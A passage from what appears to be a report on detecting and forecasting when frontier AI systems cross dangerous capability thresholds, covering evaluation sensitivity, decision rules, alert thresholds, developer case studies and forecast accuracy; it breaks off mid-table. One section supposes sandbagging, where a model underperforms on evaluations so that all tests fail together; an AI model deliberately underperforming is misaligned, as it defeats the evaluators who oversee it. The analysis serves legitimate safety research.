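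Coverage just above the threshold matters most. In one of the paper's examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5 and the sensitivity is 0.5 throughout. The tests miss the crossing completely in 8% of cases, and when they detect it, the average lag is about 1.5 points. If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the tests miss the crossing completely in about 40% of cases, but the average lag falls to 1.27 points because it excludes those cases. A short average lag is therefore reassuring only if the chance of a complete miss is also small.

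Swapping the two sensitivities, so that testing is weak up to level 6 and strong above it, makes a complete miss unlikely again but adds about 1 point to the lag. Evaluators also see little sign of rising danger beforehand. The paper therefore recommends dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and harder ones.

Its simulations also include a developer that cuts spending on new tests under competitive pressure. The early tests keep the estimate accurate until the systems exceed what those tests can measure, and the error then rises quickly around the threshold. Accurate estimates at lower capability levels could therefore give false confidence.

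### Do real tests behave like this?

The paper describes its assumptions as "unlikely to hold in practise". One is that tests have a clear order of severity, but real evidence doesn't always fit such an order. In the bacteriophage scenario, most participants said they had needed Mythos 5.2, yet feasibility scores stayed low. An evaluator who used the highest level indicated by any result would have to decide which of these results indicates a higher level.

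The assumption that there are no false positives matters even more, because the estimate depends on a single best result. Suppose 20 tests measure levels above the system's true level, and each has a 1% chance of a mistaken pass because of leaked answers, cheating or faulty grading. The chance of at least one mistaken pass is 18%. In practice, then, a pass above the threshold is only evidence that the system has crossed it, and somebody has to check it, whereas in the model it is proof.

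The formula also assumes that tests fail independently, but weak elicitation or sandbagging can make them all fail together. If the chance of this is 20%, the probability of detecting a system 3 points past the threshold falls from 78% to 62%. The probability of detection reaches 50% after 48 days instead of 34, and it never exceeds 80%, no matter how far capability rises or how many more tests of the same kind developers run.

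### When the hardest tasks are too expensive

Long tasks cost more to run, so a tight budget can rule out the tests that matter most for a high threshold. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates this with METR's original time horizon data. Horizons double roughly every seven months, and the simulated evaluators test a new system every three months from 2025 to 2030. Running an AI system on a task costs about twice as much when the task takes people twice as long.

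A full evaluation in the simulation covers tasks that the system passes between 10% and 90% of the time. When money is short, the evaluators drop the hardest tasks first. The capability threshold is a time horizon of $2^{20}$ seconds, which is about 12 days around the clock, or seven weeks of full-time work.

Bova compared two ways of turning the results into an estimate. One fits a logistic curve, as METR does. The other adds up success rates, giving harder tasks more weight, and is meant to resemble how evaluators usually judge benchmark results. The logistic estimator detected the crossing on time even with much less than the full budget. The weighted score worked well only with close to the full budget. As the budget shrank, it detected the crossing late and, increasingly often, not at all.

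The weighted score fails because removing hard tasks lowers the highest possible score. Suppose a test has five tasks, weighted 1 to 5 by difficulty, and a system at the threshold scores 8. Without the two hardest tasks, even a perfect system scores only 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

The logistic estimator doesn't need the hardest tasks because it uses how the success rate falls with task length. If the slope of the curve is 1, a full evaluation of a system with horizon $h$ covers tasks from $h/9$ to $9h$. The longest tasks account for most of the cost, so a tenth of the budget pays for every task up to length $h$. Over those tasks the success rate falls from 90% to 50%, which is enough to locate the horizon.

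This result is probably too favourable to the logistic estimator, because the simulated systems' success rates follow a logistic curve exactly. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 changed substantially with the shape of the curve. Evaluators also need tasks that are long enough. METR's January suite had none over 30 hours, which is about a tenth of the threshold in the simulation.

Bova also leaves the effect of weak elicitation to future work. If weak elicitation halved every measured horizon, the logistic estimator would detect the crossing about seven months late, which is one doubling time, even with an unlimited budget for tasks. Spending on better elicitation would then help more than spending on longer tasks.

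### How likely does a crossing have to be before a developer acts?

Since detection is late and uncertain, a developer that waits for proof will often act too late. It can instead choose the option with the lower expected loss. Let $p$ be the probability that the system has crossed the threshold. Let $c$ be the loss from a false alarm, such as from delaying a harmless product, and let $m$ be the loss from a miss, which is the expected harm from failing to respond minus the loss that responding would have caused.

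Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)c$, because it is a mistake only if the system has not crossed. Waiting has an expected cost of $pm$. The developer should therefore act if

$$pm > (1-p)c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{c+m}$$

If a missed crossing and a false alarm are equally harmful, the developer should act when a crossing is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as harmful, the developer should act when the probability of a crossing is above 10%. In the invented example of the state-space model, the first test gave a 13% probability of a crossing, which would justify a response if a miss were more than 6.7 times as harmful as a false alarm.

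The rule can also show what a decision implies. For Mythos 5.2, 32 of 100 refits put the speed-up of Anthropic's research at 2 or higher. If this share is read as a 32% probability, waiting is the better choice only if a miss is less than about 2.1 times as harmful as a false alarm. This reading is rough because refits of one statistical model don't cover every source of error, and some of the safeguards may already have been in place.

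A developer can respond in stages, with a different probability cut-off for each response, instead of making one decision about whether the system has crossed the threshold. Extra monitoring costs little, so it may be worthwhile at a 1% probability of a crossing, while cancelling a release is expensive enough that it may require 20% or more.

No developer appears to have published values for $c$ and $m$. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company would act at a probability of 5% or 50%.

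### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

Developers rarely calculate $p$, but they can build in the same caution by responding at a lower test score. An *alert threshold* is a test result set below the capability threshold to warn developers before a system reaches that capability. The distance between the two thresholds is the *safety buffer*.

The buffer has to cover both errors in the estimate and the progress expected before the next test. If the estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$, capability grows by $d$ per year and the next test is $\Delta$ years away, the alert threshold $a$ should be

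$$a = \tau - d\Delta - s\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{m}{c+m}\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses a standard deviation of 2 index points, growth of 15 points a year and quarterly tests. It leaves out random variation in growth, which would make the buffers larger.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act above this probability | Buffer for error in the estimate | Buffer including a quarter's progress |
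|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 points | 3.8 points |
| 4 | 20% | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 10% | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| 19 | 5% | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| 99 | 1% | 4.7 | 8.4 |

In these examples, progress between tests adds about as much to the buffer as error in the estimate does, or more. Testing twice as often would reduce every buffer by 1.9 points. A known elicitation gap would have to be added to the buffer in full, because it lowers every estimate.

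Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds that are meant to flag when a model may reach a "critical capability level" (Google's term for a capability threshold) before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or change the alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the existing buffer.

A developer that responds whenever it "cannot rule out" a crossing is also applying the cost rule with a low cut-off. The choice of standard can determine whether a developer has to respond. Anthropic's central estimate of the research speed-up from Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold, but the 95% confidence interval extended above it. A company that had to rule out a crossing with 95% confidence would have had to respond.

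One objection to such alarms is that they go off too early. With the 6.3-point buffer, a system that has just reached the alert threshold has less than a 0.1% chance of having already crossed the capability threshold, and at the trend rate it would take five months to reach it. Even if the buffer made no allowance for progress, nine out of ten alarms at a 10% cut-off would be false. False alarms can slow useful work, and staff may stop taking them seriously.

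There is a good case for acting on early warnings when the first response is modest. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a closer assessment and a response plan, which need not include every safeguard for the critical level. Early warning also gives the developer time to build those safeguards. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* adds that gaps in measurement bias developers towards finding that a model has not crossed a threshold, and that intermediate warning levels would counter this bias. But these arguments don't justify a disruptive response, such as stopping a release, when the probability of a crossing is very low.

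Google may also update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when the closer assessment shows the alarm was premature. But a company under deadline pressure could be tempted to explain away a real warning, a risk that *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* lists under "motivated reasoning". Publishing the old and new alert thresholds, with the reasons for each change, would let outsiders check whether the change was justified.

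### OpenAI's finding on Astra

OpenAI responded before it had settled whether GPT-6 Astra had crossed the company's highest cyber threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" capability. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and develop working attacks for them, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal.

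OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring Astra whenever it acted as an agent, including during training. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the model as Critical on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement.

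The evidence included a possible false positive. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen the answers in training. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, all disclosed only recently, between June and August. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

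Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that could run commands on the computer once someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control. These results are much closer to the definition of Critical than a benchmark score is. They are also less likely to be false positives, because the tests used real software and an attack either works or doesn't.

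Astra may have crossed the threshold before the August evaluations, or a later version may have crossed it during those weeks, so the 25 days do not measure the detection lag. The crossing date matters more for the Critical threshold than for the lower High threshold, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for High models before deployment but for Critical models during development as well. A lag in detecting a Critical model therefore leaves the developer's own staff and computers exposed even if the model is never released.

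OpenAI's caution also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and the company warned that the new safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. If Astra had turned out to be below the threshold, these delays and disruptions would have been the $c$ in the rule. OpenAI kept $c$ lower by limiting its first response to stricter controls and a partial pause instead of stopping all work on the model.

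### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Anthropic applies the safeguards for its lower biological threshold without requiring proof that a model has crossed it. It "treats" Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons, and gave the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections on the same basis. Anthropic had already done something similar in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards known as ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help.

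The CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons, is harder to judge. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* concluded that the related model Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic later based its finding for Claude Opus 5.5 largely on that model's similarity to Mythos 5.1, which was also an uncertain case.

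Comparing each new model only with its predecessor can hide a crossing. If each new model is 1 point more capable than the last and evaluators regard 1 point as a modest difference, four releases add 4 points without any single comparison causing concern. Also comparing each new model with a fixed reference model would reveal the total change.

Few tests seem able to detect a crossing of CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on tests in which people worked with the model, and the model failed to show good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical guidance. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. Sensitivity near this threshold therefore comes mainly from slow human tests that a developer can't repeat for every version of a model.

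The threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under version 3.3 of the policy, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. If the new wording is more demanding in practice, it raises $\tau$ and lowers the probability of a crossing even if the models stay the same. Findings from before and after the change would then not be comparable.

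According to gentic.news, Anthropic introduced protective measures in response to both biological thresholds, even though it had concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. These measures make a mistaken "not crossed" finding less harmful, but they also make it harder to infer from the finding what Anthropic would do if it became more certain.

### Google's alert thresholds in use

According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents, Google DeepMind's February model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. The model was then the company's most advanced for complex tasks. The alert threshold worked as intended if the model really was below the critical level, but outsiders would see the same result if the later assessment had missed a crossing.

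Helen King, a Google DeepMind vice president, said in July that the company's models had not reached the critical level for biology (Axios, *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). FutureSearch reports that the Gemini 4 Argon model card lists both critical levels for AI research as not reached. Google can use its own rate of progress as evidence for those levels because, according to its framework, outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does, though they may try harder to draw dangerous biological or cyber abilities out of a model.

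Google conducts a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A crossing during development could therefore go unnoticed until shortly before release, although the company also runs lighter checks earlier. In April, Google added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that may appear below the critical levels. These can make the response more gradual, but evaluators still have to find where each level falls on their tests.

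Later reclassifications would help show how often developers get these decisions wrong. OpenAI's move from "cannot rule out" to Critical confirmed an earlier warning, while METR's November review cast doubt on Anthropic's August finding about AI research. False alarms are harder to count because a developer that has applied safeguards as a precaution has little reason to test again whether the model needed them.

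### How much can one expensive trial settle?

When automated tests disagree, human trials are the obvious way to resolve the disagreement. The Frontier Model Forum describes them as slower and more demanding, but more realistic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

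Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus used in research. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

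This is not strong evidence that AI was useless, because the ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 30% chance of detecting a true doubling of the completion rate. Raising that chance to 80% would take more than 500 participants, over three times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

Other results from the same trial look more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

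Because the data were sparse, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a hierarchical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

Suppose a developer had defined its threshold as doubling novices' chance of success on such a task. If the uncertainty is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the pooled estimate implies about a 13% probability that the models had crossed it. Even after an eight-week trial, whether the developer had to act would depend on its cut-off, since 13% is enough to require action at a cut-off of 10% but not at 20%.

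The trial also measured what these novices could get out of the models, which may be less than the models could do. The models had no safety classifiers to block answers, and everyone received four hours of training in using AI. Participants still struggled to get accurate help with DNA assembly, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. More skilled users might have noticed the models' mistakes, so the trial provides little evidence about well-resourced attackers or a threshold such as CB-2.

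The results were also at least 180 days old when they appeared. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. At 15 index points a year, the frontier would have advanced by 7.4 points in that time, which is more than every buffer in the table above except the largest.

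## How accurate are forecasts of when a threshold will be crossed?

A developer that sets a safety buffer relies on a forecast of progress until the next test. Governments and companies use longer forecasts to judge how soon they will need stronger safeguards. Some of these forecasts can now be checked against results. Forecasters predicted several benchmark scores fairly well a year ahead, but they made large errors on tests of biology and hacking, overestimating some results and underestimating others.

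### What a fair test needs

To score a forecast fairly, evaluators first need a version fixed on a known date. In a survey run by AI Digest, 421 people predicted AI results for the end of 2025, some before OpenAI announced its o3 model and some after. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final score, and the median made afterward was about 10% above it. Pooling the two groups would make the forecasts look more accurate than either group's were.

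A forecast also has to specify the version of the test. In the second half of 2025, Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk* extended METR's trend and expected a 50% time horizon of 8 hours around April 2026. METR replaced its task suite in January, and Costa's audit found that the new suite stretches the scale. On the new suite, METR estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, later corrected to 12, so by that measure the forecast seems to have been slightly too cautious. Undoing the stretch turns the 12 hours into about 6 hours on the old suite if GPT-5 is used to link the two suites, and about 10 hours if Claude Opus 4.5 is used. It is therefore uncertain whether any system had reached 8 hours on the suite the forecaster had in mind.

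A comment on the prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* describes an informal poll of about a dozen METR staff. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the 50% time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. They also gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have an unambiguous answer.

OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, has a similar problem. Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% as the best score at the end of 2025 and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the error of the median forecast, 60%. Forecasters could limit such disputes by stating which version of the benchmark counts, how much elicitation is allowed, and whether the first published result or the latest revision decides the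 outcome.

A good score has to reward both accuracy and honest uncertainty. Over many forecasts, 80% intervals should contain the outcome 80% of the time, but a forecaster can achieve high coverage simply by making every interval enormous. The *interval score* penalises width as well as misses. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $x$ with probability $1-\alpha$, it is

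$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-x,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(x-u,\,0)$$

and lower is better. Apollo Research gave a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033 for when AI agents would match the expert baseline on RE-Bench, METR's research engineering tasks. They did so by the end of 2025, so the interval contained the outcome. Its score is its width, 7.75 years. A two-year interval that missed by one month would have scored 2 + 40/12 = 5.3, which is better.

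Forecasts meant as warnings also need to be checked for how early they come and how often they are false. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their random starting points, and predicted when each would learn to continue repeated sequences. A rule based on a precursor inside the network and a rule based on the training error ranked the models equally well, with a correlation of 0.977. But the precursor rule gave a median warning of 975 training steps and the training-error rule only 50, so the training-error rule was mostly detecting the change as it happened.

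Howe also built models that could never learn the ability. The precursor raised a false alarm in all ten of these models in one artificial language, where it was useful for another purpose. Combining it with a second signal removed the false alarms. False alarm rates are much harder to measure for frontier systems because evaluators don't have a set of strong models known to be incapable of the dangerous task. Howe's accuracy figures come from small models with a known internal mechanism, so they are weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast a biological or cyber threshold.

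### From release date to benchmark score

In early 2025, Apollo Research predicted the best scores of AI agents at the start of 2026 with a two-step method:

$$\text{Elo} = c\cdot\text{date} + d, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(e\cdot\text{Elo} + f)$$

The Elo rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. The first step fits a straight line to the ratings of the best models at each date. The second step fits an S-curve that converts a rating to a benchmark score. The letters $c$ to $f$ are constants estimated from the data.

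The researchers first tested the method on 38 older models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted the curves to the earlier groups and predicted the next group's scores. The typical error (root mean square) for frontier models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve that predicted scores directly from release dates. Replacing the Elo rating with a general factor extracted from several benchmarks reduced the error to 8.2 points, but many frontier models lacked the benchmark scores this required.

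Apollo's low-elicitation forecasts assume the simple scaffold that it ran itself, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens, while its high-elicitation forecasts include the best results on public leaderboards. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified with Apollo's scaffold and 62% with the best public one. Apollo expected agents to reach 90% around March 2026 with high elicitation, but not until January 2028 with low elicitation.

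Apollo's high forecast for SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 was 87%, and the best public result at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. For Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, the high forecast was 66% and the best result was 82%. For RE-Bench, Apollo made only one forecast, 0.73 on a scale where 1 is the expert baseline. The best result was 1.13, though it covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Apollo had warned that its RE-Bench forecast might be too low because METR had put little effort into elicitation.

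Only the first of these errors is smaller than the typical error in the backtest. That isn't very surprising, because the real forecasts looked most of a year ahead, while some of the backtest's windows covered only two months. The backtest also used question-and-answer benchmarks rather than agent tasks. Apollo had warned that its forecasts would be too conservative because its method left out reasoning models' use of extra computing power, and two of the three forecasts were too conservative. Scoring the low forecasts would require running the newer systems with Apollo's simple scaffold.

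### Several curves fit the same history

A forecaster who extrapolates a capability scale instead of benchmarks still has to choose the shape of the trend. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curve shapes on four measures of capability: its own index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, measured its error over the next six months, then added another observation and repeated this.

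On the first three measures, a pair of straight lines was most accurate, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line was most accurate, perhaps because developers have not targeted that benchmark's setting in training, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

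This comparison is closer to real forecasting than fitting all the data at once, but the winning model still benefits from hindsight. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none had come out yet. Several curves that bend upwards also performed nearly as well on each of the three measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Such curves differ little over six months but very widely over six years.

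In the Bayesian analysis of METR's tasks mentioned earlier, which fits systems' abilities and a curve over release dates together, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. Four curves fitted METR's newer task suite almost equally well: a straight line in log time, two that bend upwards and one that levels off. The curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of 125 years of human work, a level that some forecasters associate with fully automated programming. For the other three, the mean date ranges from late 2029 to mid-2032. Adding METR's older data did not settle which curve fits best.

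The definition of success mattered less than the shape of the curve. Tasks that take people equally long differ greatly in difficulty for AI, so an 80% success rate is much easier on a task of average difficulty than on a random task of the same length. The two definitions give horizons that differ by roughly a factor of ten. With an even mix of the two upward-bending curves, switching definitions moved the forecast date for a 125-year horizon by only about ten months, because the horizon soon grows tenfold at that rate.

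### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data are equally compatible with an approaching plateau. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading systems, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025:

$$h(t) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 t + \delta_2)$$

Here $h$ is the horizon at date $t$, $\gamma$ is the ceiling, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ set the steepness and timing. They estimated that the inflection point, where growth is fastest, had already occurred, on 6 June 2025.

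An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the paper's estimate of an inflection in early June 2025 implies a ceiling that can be checked against later systems. METR's horizons were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. The curve must therefore have been at about 110 minutes in early June, which puts the ceiling just under 4 hours. In December 2025, two months before the date on the paper, METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same task suite, which was 4 hours 49 minutes. Opus 4.6 then reached the equivalent of 6 to 10 hours on that suite.

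The way Ge and colleagues measured errors made their fit look better than it was. They minimised squared errors in minutes, so a 20% error for GPT-5 counted about 650 times as much as a 20% error for the original GPT-4. Their curve therefore followed the last few systems closely, but the long exponential rise before them had little effect on it. Its squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve, but METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not fair and that they tested the curves on the same data they used to fit them.

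Their second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model, with an inflection point in November 2024, and one for reasoning, with an inflection point in June 2026. Until about July 2026, the combined curve stays close to METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months. Starting from GPT-5, that trend gives about 4 hours for February 2026, so Opus 4.6 was ahead of both forecasts.

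A plateau after July 2026 would be hard to see in time horizons, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR found that an index of benchmarks has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which is evidence against a slowdown, but the finding covers only a few months after the predicted turning point. Ge and colleagues present the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast, and they expect progress to continue if researchers make another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

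### A cyber trend that kept getting faster

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) estimates for cyber tasks show how quickly a fitted trend can become outdated. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. For a threshold four doublings away, the change from 8 to 4.7 months alone brings the expected crossing forward by about 13 months.

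The February estimate had seemed fairly robust because leaving out any single model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this check only tests whether a single past model determined the trend, not whether the next models will follow it. AISI describes its curve as a summary of past results and explicitly not as a prediction.

Nobody knows exactly how far the new models exceeded the trend, because the suite has only six tasks of 8 hours or more and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. A later version of Mythos Preview did better than the one AISI first tested, and became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A forecast that names only "Mythos Preview" would therefore be unclear about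 which version counts.

### What panels of forecasters expected

People can consider things that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a new training method. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40%, against a result of 40.7%) and RE-Bench (1.1, against 1.13). The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high, and the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some participants expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny. Others thought the tasks would remain hard.

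About 81% of the participants' 80% intervals for the five benchmarks contained the result, which suggests excellent calibration overall, but coverage was only 70% for Cybench. Because all participants were predicting the same five results, their 684 intervals provide much less evidence of calibration than 684 separate forecasts would. The participants were also unusual, since half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those with such short timelines were no more accurate on the benchmarks than the rest.

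The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a broader panel of AI experts, along with *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. In late 2025, it asked them to predict the best AI system's score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

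This miss looks less dramatic given how small the test was. According to a reader's comment on the article, the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved three distinct problems in total. A system with a true success rate of 20% would solve at least five of 15 about one time in six. The question also asks for the best score by any system, which favors lucky results. Even so, the result came about five years before 2030, when the median expert expected it.

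In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. That estimate exceeded the public's median forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

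The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for an 80% horizon of 8 hours. Together with their forecast for the end of 2026, this implies that a little more than one doubling would take about three years or more, whereas recent doublings had taken about four months. The panel seems to have expected a sharp slowdown, although medians from separate questions, taken together, may not match any one expert's view.

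### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The largest error in timing was in biology. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 strong generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory protocols. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but according to the institute, OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

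*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that the model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Because the crossing came so soon after the survey, the forecasters may have been wrong mainly about what existing systems could already do, so better estimates of current capability would have helped them more than a better theory of progress.

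The forecast was important because the same experts thought an AI that matched the top team on the test would increase the risk of an epidemic. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level. An evaluator who used this test as an alert threshold would have expected, from the forecast, to have years to prepare.

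Forecasters made the opposite error about the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. While the trial was under way, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about its result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecasts were that 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those with only the internet would complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

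Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the forecast of 27% and the observed success rate of about 5%. Four of the 77 people succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13% for the true rate. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 16%. Virologists predicted 40%, perhaps because they underestimated how hard the work is for beginners. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected a success rate of 7% if the trial were repeated with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models.

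These two errors are compatible if AI can answer questions about a protocol more easily than it can help a novice carry it out. They also show why a forecast must specify the indicator it will be judged by. Forecasting AI Futures gave late 2025 as the median date by which AI could help novices acquire and use biological weapons. That date looks late when judged by the virology test, but it may have been too early when judged by the trial, whose participants used models from mid-2025.

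### Forecasting a developer's own decision

A few forecasts concern official thresholds. Participants in the AI Digest survey estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk levels during 2025. The median forecast was 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rises happened. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

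The usual score for such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not:

$$\frac{(1-0.60)^2 + (1-0.65)^2 + (1-0.30)^2}{3} = 0.26$$

Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to all three questions would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill. Epoch AI attributes the missed biological forecast mainly to forecasters underestimating how much models could help people without expert training.

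Questions about when a threshold will be crossed can depend on a company's decision as well as on capability. Forecasting AI Futures lists a 37% forecast that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system before the end of 2025. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, so forecasters presumably read the question as requiring a definite finding that a model had crossed the threshold. A forecast of when $\theta$ passes $\tau$ can differ greatly from a forecast of when a developer announces it, and only the announcement has a date that everyone can check.

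### Do forecasters generally underestimate AI?

The table compares the forecasts and extrapolated trends with what happened. "Above" means capability, or the developer's risk rating, was higher than forecast.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Direction | Size of error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, start of 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | Below | 6 points | Apollo Research |
| Cybench, start of 2026 | 66% | 82% | Above | 16 points | Apollo Research |
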